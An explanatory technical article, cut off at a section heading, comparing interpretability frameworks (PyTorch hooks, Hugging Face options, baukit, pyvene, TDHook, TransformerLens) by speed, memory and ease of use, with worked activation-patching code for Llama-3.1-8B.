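# Software for looking inside language models: how interpretability frameworks trade speed, memory and ease of use

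## What interpretability software does and where the cost arises

A language model computes a very large number of intermediate values as it predicts the next word of a text. Interpretability researchers study those values to find out how the model arrives at its answers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the mechanistic branch of the field to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The work needs software that can copy these values while the model is running and, often, replace them with different ones.

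Most interpretability software is built on PyTorch, the Python library that most open models are written in. PyTorch can run a model one operation at a time (eager execution), and it lets researchers attach functions, called hooks, to the model's components. This approach is flexible but slow. Companies that serve models to many users run them in inference engines, programs such as vLLM and SGLang that generate text as fast as the hardware permits. Much of the engines' speed comes from being designed on the assumption that users won't need the model's intermediate values. Interpretability frameworks differ mainly in how much of PyTorch's flexibility they give up for the speed of an inference engine.

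Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta released in 2024, is convenient for comparing the frameworks because it is small by present standards, fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), and has published timings for several of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads in each layer.

### One token's path through the model

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, for each one. This embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own.

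Each layer makes two additions. If $x$ is the residual vector on arrival, then

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(x')),$$

where "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size.

Attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, start from a score $s_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens and derive from it the weight $a_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and the output $o_i$ for token $i$:

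$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i1}v_1 + \dots + a_{ii}v_i .$$

The $s_{ij}$ are the attention scores, and the weights $a_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, a table with one row and one column per token. The sums stop at $i$ because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Each Llama layer has 32 heads of width $d = 128$ that do this in parallel, and a further matrix maps their combined result back into the residual stream. Each group of four heads shares one key and one value per token, so a token has 8 keys and 8 values per layer instead of 32 of each.

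The second addition comes from the MLP, which works on each token separately. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the MLP's three matrices for Llama-3-8B, which has the same shape. Two of them each widen the vector from 4,096 to 14,336 numbers. The MLP passes one of the wide vectors through a smooth nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other, and the third matrix brings the result back to 4,096 numbers.

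After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the residual vector into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens in its configuration table, so each position has 128,256 logits. For the Colosseum prompt, only the last position matters, because its logits are the scores for " Rome" and every other possible next token.

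### Four operations and one experiment

Reading means copying an activation out of the model, for instance to train a probe, which is a small classifier that detects some property from the activation. Replacing means changing an activation before later layers use it. A researcher may set it to zero, add a vector to it (steering), or overwrite it with the activation from another run (patching). Differentiating means computing the gradient of some output, such as one logit, with respect to an activation, which predicts how a small change to the activation would affect that output. In generation, the model writes a whole answer while the tool reads or replaces activations at every step.

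The first two cover a good deal of applied work. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveyed 20 methods that act on a model while it runs, and found that each needed to read, to write, or to write on a condition. One of the conditional methods compares the hidden state at layer 12 with a stored direction. If the two are similar enough, it adds a refusal-promoting vector at layers 15 to 23 in the same pass. The tool therefore has to follow the order of the layers and pass the result of the comparison from layer 12 to the later ones.

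A small activation-patching experiment, which uses reading and replacing once each, puts all the tools on the same footing. It borrows its prompts from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and it has three steps:

1. Run Llama-3.1-8B on "The Louvre is in" and copy the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrite the residual stream at the same place with the saved vector.
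3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the logits for " Paris" and " Rome".

Layer numbers here start from 0, as in the Hugging Face implementation of the model, so 15 layers follow the patch. The two buildings' names may split into different numbers of tokens, so the best way for a script to find the last position is to count from the end.

With $D$ for the " Paris" logit minus the " Rome" logit, a convenient score is

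$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}{D_{\text{Louvre}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}} .$$

The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model answers as though the prompt had been about the Louvre. The patch leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so later attention heads can still attend to "Colosseum". A score near 1 suggests that the information about the city had already reached the last token by layer 16, while a score near 0 suggests that later heads still copy it from earlier tokens.

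A single number of this kind is weak evidence. It reflects only what differs between the two prompts, here the landmark, and not how the model detects that the text is English or that the sentence calls for a place. The result also depends on the direction of the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that works only if two others are both correct. Repairing just one of the two in a run on the corrupted prompt has no effect, while damaging either one in a run on the clean prompt breaks the behaviour. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proposes a test with two interventions that patching a single site omits.

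Researchers rarely run just one patching experiment. Repeating the experiment at every layer and at five token positions takes 160 patched runs, and patching each attention head in turn takes 1,024. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate the results of these runs.

### The memory arithmetic

Llama's dimensions fix the size of everything a tool might save. The figures below assume 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each.

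| Tensor | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8.03 billion × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| Residual stream, one token, one layer | 4,096 × 2 bytes | 8 KiB |
| Residual stream, 500,000 tokens, all layers | 8 KiB × 32 × 500,000 | 131 GB |
| Attention patterns, one prompt of 2,048 tokens | 32 layers × 32 heads × 2,048² × 2 bytes | 8.6 GB |
| Logits, one prompt of 2,048 tokens | 2,048 × 128,256 × 2 bytes | 0.5 GB |
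| Keys and values, one token, all layers | 2 × 8 × 128 × 32 × 2 bytes | 128 KiB |

The patching experiment saves only 8 KiB, so nearly all the memory it needs is for the model's weights. A dataset for training probes can be much larger. For a modest corpus of half a million tokens, the residual streams alone exceed the memory of an 80 GB GPU. Saving one layer instead of 32 reduces the total to 4.1 GB. If the corpus consists of 1,000 prompts and the probe needs only the last token of each, the total falls to 8 MB. A tool that lets researchers select activations before saving them can therefore reduce a dataset too large for GPU memory to a file that fits easily on a laptop.

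Large captures also have to leave the GPU over a comparatively low-bandwidth link. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that if the model produces tensors faster than this link can transfer them, the tensors accumulate in GPU memory and eventually block the computation.

The size of attention patterns grows with the square of the prompt's length, so at 4,096 tokens the 8.6 GB become 34 GB. Nearly half of each pattern is zeros because a token cannot attend to later ones, but an ordinary tensor still stores those zeros.

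Gradients raise the bill even when the researcher wants only one of them. To find out how the " Paris" logit depends on the residual stream after layer 16, PyTorch works backwards from the logits, and at each nonlinear step it needs the values that the forward pass had there. A plain forward pass discards these as it goes. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, added up what training has to keep for one layer of a GPT-style transformer and arrived at

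$$sbh\left(34 + 5\,\frac{as}{h}\right) \text{ bytes,}$$

for $b$ sequences of $s$ tokens, width $h$ and $a$ heads. With Llama's width and heads and a single prompt of 2,048 tokens, the bracket comes to 34 + 80, and 32 layers need about 31 GB.

That estimate is too high for Llama, which has fewer keys and values and doesn't use dropout (the random masking that accounts for three fifths of the second term), though its MLP is larger. Adjusting for these differences gives roughly 20 GB, including 8.6 GB for the attention patterns. Interpretability work can often use less memory. The weights are frozen, so the linear layers don't need to keep their inputs, and a gradient that goes back only to layer 16 requires nothing from the layers before it.

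Gradient checkpointing saves more memory because PyTorch keeps only the input to each layer, about 0.5 GB for this prompt, and recomputes the other activations one layer at a time during the backward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues found that training runs took 30 to 40% longer with it.

### Why inference engines are fast, and what gets in their way

An engine handles a request in two phases. It first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding), with each step waiting for the one before. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decoding. Each decoding step has to move nearly all 16 GB of weights from the GPU's main memory to its arithmetic units. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the bandwidth of an A100 GPU as 1.5 to 2.0 terabytes per second,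 so a step takes roughly 8 to 10 milliseconds, however little arithmetic a single token requires.

The patching experiment involves only prefill. It consists of two forward passes over a handful of tokens, and the result is in the logits at the end of the second pass. It gains little from most of the machinery described below.

**KV cache.** To compute attention for a new token, the model uses the token's query and the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Those keys and values no longer change, so the engine stores them, at 128 KiB per token for Llama-3.1-8B. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) explains that vLLM sizes this cache at start-up by running a dummy forward pass, measuring peak memory use and giving the cache the memory that remains. Any GPU memory that an interpretability tool uses therefore reduces the space available for the cache. The attention patterns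 of one 2,048-token prompt take up as much memory as the keys and values of 65,536 tokens. Blum and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama with five sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, so the engine could handle only about 35 requests at once instead of 50.

The cache can also spoil a result. A patch after layer 16 changes the keys and values that later layers compute for that token, and if the model goes on to generate text, every new token attends to the changed versions. Researchers usually want this effect. Prefix caching is riskier. When a prompt begins with text that vLLM has already processed, this feature reuses the stored keys and values, in blocks of 16 tokens by default. The model then never computes the residual stream for those tokens, so a hook can't read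 it. Worse, an unmodified request could reuse keys and values from a patched one unless the tool keeps them separate.

**Continuous batching.** Once the weights have reached the arithmetic units, the engine can use them for many requests as easily as for one. Kwon and colleagues explain that requests arrive and finish at different times, so engines re-form the batch after every step, and new requests can join without waiting for the others to finish. For a tool, this creates what *Undercurrent* (2026) calls the attribution problem. Each layer receives one flat table that mixes stretches of some prompts with single new tokens from other requests. The last token of the Louvre prompt could be in any row, and the request's next token may be in a different row one step later.

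Reading activations for a particular request requires a map from rows in the batch to requests, which *Undercurrent* builds from undocumented parts of vLLM. Replacing activations is riskier, because a vector written to the wrong row changes another user's answer. A hook that waits for a decision holds up every request in the batch.

A forward pass consists of many small GPU programs, or kernels. In eager execution, the CPU launches them one by one, and the GPU may sit idle between launches. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence once and replays it with far less CPU work. The recording fixes tensor shapes and memory addresses, so engines record a separate graph for each of a range of batch sizes and pad real batches to fit. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports prefill timings for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on four GPUs. A graph of the complete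 pass ran 1.93 times as fast as eager execution, and a graph that left some operations to run eagerly was 1.70 times as fast. The advantage held steady over a 32-fold range of prompt lengths, which suggests that the graphs save time by removing launch overhead.

Replaying a CUDA graph does not execute ordinary Python, so a PyTorch hook may run while the graph is recorded and then never again, whether it reads activations or replaces them. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the engine by default uses full graphs for pure decoding and leaves only attention outside the graphs for batches that include prefill. A hook on the residual stream can therefore fail in both phases. The simple fix is to turn the graphs off, which slows the engine. Newer tools build the copying of activations into the graph itself.

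Even a capture that works during replay can change the model's output, because compilers merge neighbouring operations and reading the value between them prevents the merge. Yu and colleagues found that on a small Qwen model, copying out the queries and keys slightly changed the 16-bit output, while copying out the residual stream left it bit-for-bit identical.

A textbook implementation of attention writes the full table of scores to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights and reads them again to combine the values. FlashAttention, by Dao and colleagues, merges these steps into one kernel. It loads keys and values in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip, and for each query it keeps only a running maximum, a running sum and a partial output. When a new block raises the maximum, the kernel rescales the sum and the partial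 output. The result is exact. In their test on GPT-2 medium, the forward and backward passes together took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7, and memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The amount of arithmetic went up because the backward pass recomputes the scores block by block. This recomputation also means that the attention patterns don't have to be stored for the gradient, which reduces the 20 GB estimated above to about 11 GB.

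This optimisation is the most awkward one for anyone who wants to look at attention patterns, because the patterns are never stored in main GPU memory, so hooks cannot read them there. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) outlines the history of the kernel's later versions, which have concentrated on keeping the arithmetic units busy and still do not store the patterns. A researcher who needs them can return to the textbook implementation or compute the scores a second time. When Blum and colleagues recomputed the scores in a serving engine, with Llama-3.1-8B and prompts of 16,000 tokens, the mean time between output tokens rose by 22.7%. Access to the residual stream and the MLP does not have this problem.

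**Tensor parallelism** can be used when a model is too big for one GPU, and it splits the matrices of every layer across several. With four GPUs, each would hold 8 of Llama's 32 heads and 3,584 of its 14,336 MLP units. In the standard scheme, as Korthikanti and colleagues describe it, only the activations inside the attention and MLP blocks are split, and every GPU has a full copy of each block's input. A tool can therefore read the residual stream from any one GPU, but it has to collect heads and MLP units from all of them. To replace the residual stream, it must make the same change on every GPU, or the copies will differ.

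Inference engines run only forward passes and reuse each activation's memory as soon as they can, so they don't keep the activations that a backward pass needs. Methods that require gradients therefore run in ordinary PyTorch, which can still use FlashAttention and split a model across GPUs.

The remaining overhead matters more when a task takes more forward passes. If a hook on each of 32 layers takes 50 microseconds, the hooks add 1.6 milliseconds to each pass. Nobody running the patching experiment would notice that delay. But Yu and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM at about 7 milliseconds per output token under moderate load, so the same hooks would increase the time for a 1,000-token answer from 7 seconds to 8.6.

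Giving up CUDA graphs slows generation far more than that. Blum and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B in two research frameworks that run eagerly. The mean time between tokens was 154% longer in NNsight and 443% longer in TransformerLens than in vLLM without steering. These figures reflect differences between whole software stacks, since adding one vector is trivial work for a GPU. When the steering was compiled into vLLM's own graph, it added 1.2%.

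## PyTorch hooks on Hugging Face models

Hugging Face's Transformers library is the usual way to load an open model into PyTorch. It builds the model as a tree of modules, which are PyTorch objects that hold weights and compute their outputs in a `forward` method. In Llama-3.1-8B, `model.model.layers[16]` is layer 16. It contains an attention module, `self_attn`, and an MLP module, `mlp`, which in turn contain modules for the individual matrices. A researcher can attach a hook to any of these modules without editing the model's code. Most interpretability frameworks rely on the same hooks, as Poupart (2025) observes in *TDHook*, so they tend to share the hooks' limits.

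### How a hook runs

When code calls a module, as in `layer(x)`, PyTorch runs the pre-hooks, then `forward`, then the forward hooks, according to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum. If a hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the original input or output. Calling `layer.forward(x)` directly skips these hooks.

| Registration method | When the hook runs | What it can replace |
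|---|---|---|
| `register_forward_pre_hook` | before `forward` | the module's inputs |
| `register_forward_hook` | after `forward` | the module's output |
| `register_full_backward_hook` | during the backward pass | the gradient that goes back to earlier modules |

According to PyTorch's *Modules* (2026), inputs reach a hook in a tuple, even if there is only one, while the output arrives in whatever form the module returned it. The hook doesn't receive arguments passed by name unless the researcher registers it with `with_kwargs=True`. Llama's layers pass everything to `self_attn` by name, so an ordinary pre-hook there receives an empty tuple.

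*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a pre-hook on this same model. On the prompt "The truth is the", the hook sets three of layer 16's 14,336 MLP units to 10 at the last token, and the model outputs "lie" instead of "truth". No module outputs those units, because the MLP computes them inside `forward` by multiplying its two wide vectors together. The product is the input to the third matrix, `down_proj`, so a pre-hook there can change it.

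### The patching experiment

The output of layer 16 is the residual stream after layer 16, so one forward hook can read it and another can replace it.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16, device_map="cuda")
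layer = model.model.layers[16]
paris, rome = [tok.encode(w, add_special_tokens=False)[0]
               for w in (" Paris", " Rome")]
saved = {}

def read(module, args, output):
    saved["louvre"] = output[:, -1].clone()

def patch(module, args, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, -1] = saved["louvre"]
    return output

def nothing(module, args, output):
    pass

def run(prompt, hook):
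    inputs = tok(prompt, return_tensors="pt").to("cuda")
    with torch.no_grad(), layer.register_forward_hook(hook):
        logits = model(**inputs).logits[0, -1].float()
    return (logits[paris] - logits[rome]).item()

d_louvre = run("The Louvre is in", read)
d_colosseum = run("The Colosseum is in", nothing)
d_patched = run("The Colosseum is in", patch)
score = (d_patched - d_colosseum) / (d_louvre - d_colosseum)
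```

`register_forward_hook` returns a handle, and the `with` statement uses it to remove the hook when the run ends, even if the run fails. The `clone()` in `read` saves memory. `output[:, -1]` is a view of the full tensor, so storing it without cloning would keep the whole tensor in memory. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, that's 16 MiB instead of 8 KiB.

The 16-bit format also limits the experiment's precision. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so if the logits are in that range, a patch with a small effect may appear to have none. Loading the model in 32 bits fixes this but doubles the weights' memory to 32 GB.

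### Gradients

To differentiate, the researcher drops `torch.no_grad()`, and PyTorch then records what a backward pass needs. It would normally record this for all 32 layers. Freezing the weights with `model.requires_grad_(False)` and starting the record at layer 16 avoids the waste:

```python
def start_here(module, args, output):
    saved["h"] = output.detach().requires_grad_()
    return saved["h"]
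```

After a run on the Colosseum prompt with this hook, calling `backward()` on the difference between the two logits leaves the gradient in `saved["h"].grad`. If $g$ is that gradient at the last token and $h$ the residual vector there, attribution patching estimates the effect of the patch as

$$D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}} \approx g \cdot (h_{\text{Louvre}} - h_{\text{Colosseum}}) .$$

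This saves nothing for a single patch, but it can replace the 160 patched runs. If the record starts at the embeddings and you call `retain_grad()` on every layer's output, two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every layer and position.

Backward hooks are for changing the gradient itself, so none of the above needs one. Some attribution methods, for example, replace the derivative of a nonlinear step with their own rule. PyTorch gives the hook gradients only for inputs passed as positional arguments, and it raises an error if any code modifies the module's inputs or outputs in place. The older `register_backward_hook` is deprecated. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that it often returned the gradients of one operation inside the module instead of those of the whole module, which happened to be right for a convolution but wrong for a linear layer.

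### Common mistakes

Forgetting to remove a hook is the classic mistake. Suppose a notebook cell registers `patch` without the `with` statement and then crashes. Every later run on the Colosseum prompt, including the intended unpatched baseline, will contain the Louvre vector. The numerator of the score becomes zero, so layer 16 appears not to matter. Running a cell twice can also distort results, because a steering hook registered twice adds its vector twice.

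Tuples cause a failure that is harder to notice because it produces no error message. Older versions of Transformers returned a tuple from each Llama layer, so a lot of published code uses `output[0]` to get the residual stream. Current versions return a plain tensor, as in the sample code in Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, and `output[0]` then selects the first prompt in the batch. The next index, `[:, -1]`, was meant to pick the last token but now picks the last of the 4,096 coordinates for every token. Attention modules still return a tuple, so it helps to print the output's type and shape before relying on a hook.

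Module names vary between model families. Layer 16 is `model.model.layers[16]` in Llama, `model.transformer.h[16]` in GPT-2 and `model.gpt_neox.layers[16]` in the Pythia models. A wrong path raises an error, but no error appears when two families use the same name for modules that do different things. In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` rescales the input to the MLP, while in Gemma 2 it rescales the output of attention before the layer adds it to the residual stream. PyTorch's `named_modules()` helps with an unfamiliar architecture by listing every module in the model. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* also describes a tool that logs a slice of each module's input and output to a nested JSON file.

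Calling `model.generate()` changes the shape of the activations a hook receives, because with the KV cache every pass after the first covers only one new token. The `patch` hook above would overwrite the activation at the last prompt token and then at every generated token the model processes, because each is the last token of its own pass. A hook that should act only on the prompt has to remove or disable itself after the first pass. The `read` hook would overwrite its saved vector on every pass and keep only the final one. Even a hook that saves everything gets no activation for the last generated token, since the model stops before processing it.

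In a batch, the tokeniser pads shorter prompts to the length of the longest. If it pads on the right, position −1 is a padding token in each of the shorter prompts. Setting `tok.padding_side = "left"` puts the last real token of every prompt at position −1.

### What module hooks cannot reach

A hook can reach a value computed inside a `forward` method only if that value enters or leaves a module. In Llama, the outputs of the 32 attention heads enter `o_proj` side by side, so a pre-hook can split them into 32 vectors of 128 numbers and patch one head. A hook on `q_proj` can reach the queries, but the model then rotates them to encode each token's position, and hooks can't reach the rotated queries because they exist only inside the attention module.

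A pre-hook on `post_attention_layernorm` can read the residual stream between attention and the MLP. If the hook returns a new tensor, only the MLP's input changes, because the layer has kept the original to add to the MLP's output. To change the stream itself, the researcher can make the same change to the output of `self_attn`.

Attention patterns are the largest gap in what hooks can access. With the fused kernels that Transformers normally uses, `self_attn` returns `None` instead of the pattern. Calling `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` switches to the textbook computation without reloading the model, and a forward hook on `self_attn` can then read the pattern as the second item of the output. Replacing that item has no effect because the module has already used the pattern before the hook runs.

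Hugging Face's *Attention backends* says that eager attention is slower, but gives no timings. It also uses more memory as prompts get longer. With Llama's dimensions, one layer's scores take 0.27 GB at 2,048 tokens, and the eager code briefly needs another 0.54 GB to convert them to attention weights in 32 bits. This fits easily in a GPU's memory if nothing keeps the patterns after each layer. At 16,384 tokens, the same two tensors take 17 GB and 34 GB, and a single layer can exhaust an 80 GB GPU that also holds the model's weights. The landmark prompts are so short that switching to eager attention adds practically no time or memory. Older versions of Transformers switched automatically when a user asked for attention weights, according to Hugging Face's *[BERT] Add support for sdpa*, so a script could become slower with only a warning to explain it.

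Transformers lets users register their own attention function, which receives the module, queries, keys and values. The function can compute or edit the attention pattern in layer 16 and leave the other 31 layers to the faster fused kernel. Hugging Face warns that the library passes no mask unless the user also registers a mask function under the same name. Tokens may then attend to later ones, and the library raises no error.

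### The built-in option: output_hidden_states

Reading the residual stream without changing it doesn't require a hook. Calling the model with `output_hidden_states=True` returns the stream at every layer, as a tuple of 33 tensors for Llama-3.1-8B. The first tensor is the embeddings, so the stream after layer 16 is the 17th. The last has already been through the model's final normalisation, so it isn't on the same scale as the others.

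Transformers collects these tensors with its own forward hooks. It used to replace the modules' `forward` methods during each call and restore them afterwards, but when two threads ran the same model, this scrambled the results and made memory use keep growing. Cyrilvallez (2026), a Hugging Face developer, switched to hooks in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* and timed the new version on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with two sequences of 56 tokens. A pass took 33.3 milliseconds without capture and 34.1 milliseconds when capturing attention patterns.

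The option's main drawback is memory use. The tuple keeps every layer's output, which an ordinary forward pass would discard, until the caller releases it. For a batch of 64 prompts of 2,048 tokens, the 33 tensors take 35 GB and the logits another 34 GB. Together with 16 GB of weights, they exceed the capacity of an 80 GB GPU. A hook that copies only the last token's hidden state after layer 16 keeps half a megabyte for the same batch, and passing `logits_to_keep=1` stops the model from computing unneeded logits.

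Scripts often append each batch's tuple to a list on the GPU and save the list at the end, so memory use grows with the size of the dataset and the script may crash after hours of work. Selecting the needed tokens' activations and moving them to the CPU after each batch keeps GPU memory use from growing.

### Thin wrappers: baukit, pyvene and TDHook

baukit, a small library by David Bau, tidies up the routine parts of using hooks. Its `Trace` object takes a model and a module's name, attaches a hook for the length of a `with` block, stores the output and removes the hook afterwards. `TraceDict` does the same for a list of modules. An optional editing function replaces the output, which is all the patching experiment needs, and another option stops the forward pass once the chosen layer has run. For a probe on layer 16, stopping there saves nearly half the computation. The user still has to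 know the model's module names and handle tuples.

pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2024, turns the intervention into a configuration. For the patching experiment, this states the layer (16), the component (the block's output) and the type of intervention (a swap). The researcher then supplies the Colosseum prompt as the base, the Louvre prompt as the source, and a token position in each. Since the configuration is data, a script can generate one for every layer and position, and Poupart recommends pyvene for large sweeps of this kind. Interventions can also have trainable parameters. One type learns a rotation of the residual stream and swaps only a few of the rotated coordinates, to find the directions that carry a particular variable. Writing that with bare hooks takes considerably more code.

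TDHook includes more than 25 ready-made methods for attribution, probing, steering and editing weights. It depends only on PyTorch and tensordict, a library for handling named groups of tensors. Installing it takes about half as much disk space as installing TransformerLens. The researcher specifies which activations to read and which to replace, and TDHook registers the hooks, runs the model and removes them. Poupart designed it for models with several inputs or outputs, such as a chess network that returns both a move and a probability of winning.

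Poupart also compared TDHook with Captum, a PyTorch library with more than 30 attribution methods, on integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. TDHook was up to twice as fast when there were several targets. Poupart attributes this to Captum differentiating only one number at a time, while TDHook can handle a vector. The advantage should therefore shrink for a single target, such as the difference between " Paris" and " Rome". Captum is also memory-efficient. The paper's language-model experiments use GPT-2, and support for several GPUs is left to future work, so TDHook's behaviour on large models is largely untested.

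### When plain hooks are enough

Plain hooks suit new architectures best because they work as soon as the model's code is released, whereas a wrapper with its own component names can't be used until someone maps those names to the model's modules. Hooks also fit into existing training code, where a researcher might add a probe's loss to the training objective and backpropagate through both the probe and the model. If that code uses gradient checkpointing, each layer's forward pass runs a second time, so a hook that appends to a list will record every activation twice.

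PyTorch hooks need no libraries beyond those that run the model, which makes an experiment easier to reproduce years later. A model loaded with 4-bit weights keeps its module names, so the same hooks attach to it.

Hooks require more code for each point of access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed six lines to edit three units with a PyTorch hook and three lines with NNsight. The difference hardly matters for one edit, but the code for an experiment that reads from one set of modules and writes to another soon consists mostly of small functions that pass values to each other through a shared dictionary.

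## TransformerLens: one interface for many models

TransformerLens handles much of the bookkeeping that plain hooks leave to the researcher. It gives the same activation the same name in every model it loads, so a script written for GPT-2 will often run on Llama after you change one string. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, because he found plenty of good open-source software for using and training models but very little for examining them. He took much of the interface from Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. He explains in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that he wanted as little delay as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result.

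The library has two ways to load a model. The original, HookedTransformer, runs the model in TransformerLens's own code. Version 3.0 (April 2026) introduced TransformerBridge, which runs Hugging Face's code behind the same interface. The bridge is the better choice for new projects, but much published code and teaching material still depends on HookedTransformer and its conventions.

### HookedTransformer

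HookedTransformer is a single implementation of the transformer with settings for the differences between GPT-2, Llama and other model families. `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` downloads the Hugging Face weights, rearranges them into a standard layout and loads them into this implementation.

Because TransformerLens has its own forward pass, it can put a hook point on every activation it computes. A hook point is a small PyTorch module that returns its input unchanged, providing a place to attach an ordinary PyTorch hook. Researchers can therefore read values such as the rotated queries and raw attention scores, which Hugging Face's Llama computes inside `self_attn`, where hooks can't reach them. They can also edit the attention pattern, because the hook runs before the layer uses the pattern to combine the value vectors.

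The residual stream after layer 16 is `blocks.16.hook_resid_post` in every model with that many layers. The patching experiment needs only that name and two methods:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", device="cuda", dtype=torch.bfloat16)
name = "blocks.16.hook_resid_post"
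paris = model.to_single_token(" Paris")
rome = model.to_single_token(" Rome")

def diff(logits):
    last = logits[0, -1].float()
    return last[paris] - last[rome]

def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, -1] = cache[hook.name][:, -1]
    return resid

logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Louvre is in", names_filter=name)
d_louvre = diff(logits)
d_colosseum = diff(model("The Colosseum is in"))
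d_patched = diff(model.run_with_hooks(
    "The Colosseum is in", fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)]))
score = (d_patched - d_colosseum) / (d_louvre - d_colosseum)
```

`run_with_cache` returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. `run_with_hooks` attaches the listed hooks for one run and then removes them. An error inside a hook can still leave hooks attached, so Nanda suggests calling `model.reset_hooks()` when results start to look odd. `to_single_token` raises an error if its string is more than one token, which catches a common mistake in choosing the answers to compare.

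TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the start of an input string by default, even for models that weren't trained with one. Attention heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing useful to attend to, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Llama's tokeniser already adds the token but GPT-2's doesn't, so the same GPT-2 prompt can give different logits in TransformerLens and Hugging Face, with every word one position later in TransformerLens.

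Researchers can patch every layer and position by calling `run_with_hooks` inside two nested loops. The demo notebook does this on GPT-2 Small. The clean prompt mentions John and Mary, says that Mary gave some milk, and stops just before the recipient, who should be " John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk. The " John" logit is 4.28 higher than the " Mary" logit on the clean prompt and 2.74 lower on the corrupted one. Patching the residual stream restores the right answer only at the repeated name in the early layers and only at the last token in the late layers. Nanda concludes that heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information from the repeated name to the last token.

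### Limiting what the cache keeps

Without `names_filter`, `run_with_cache` saves the activation at every hook point. This causes no problems on the landmark prompts, but on a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the cache for Llama-3.1-8B would hold every attention table as both scores and weights, and these tables alone would take 17 GB in 16-bit numbers. By comparison, the residual stream after layer 16 takes 16 MiB.

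The filter can be one name, a list of names or a function that accepts or rejects each name. It selects hook points, not token positions, so a probe that needs only the last token still gets all 2,048. For such a probe, it's better to pass `run_with_hooks` a function that copies out the last position. Adding `stop_at_layer=17` ends the pass after layer 16 and skips the remaining 15 layers, so there are no logits to compare.

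Some hook points are off by default because their activations take so much memory. Each attention head's separate contribution to the residual stream is a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and each layer has 32 heads, so storing these contributions across all layers would take another 17 GB for the same long prompt. `set_use_attn_result(True)` turns on the hook point for them. `set_use_split_qkv_input(True)` gives the queries, keys and values their own copies of the residual stream, so a researcher can patch the input to a head's queries without changing the input to its keys or values.

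Hook points also accept backward hooks, which receive the gradient with respect to the activation. For attribution patching, one backward pass can collect the gradients at every layer:

```python
grads = {}

def keep(grad, hook):
    grads[hook.name] = grad

model.requires_grad_(False)
model.embed.requires_grad_(True)
every_layer = lambda n: n.endswith("hook_resid_post")
with torch.enable_grad(), model.hooks(bwd_hooks=[(every_layer, keep)]):
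    diff(model("The Colosseum is in")).backward()
```

The embedding matrix has to stay trainable here because PyTorch raises an error when there is nothing to differentiate. Freezing all the other weights avoids storing a second set of 8 billion numbers for their gradients.

### Weight processing

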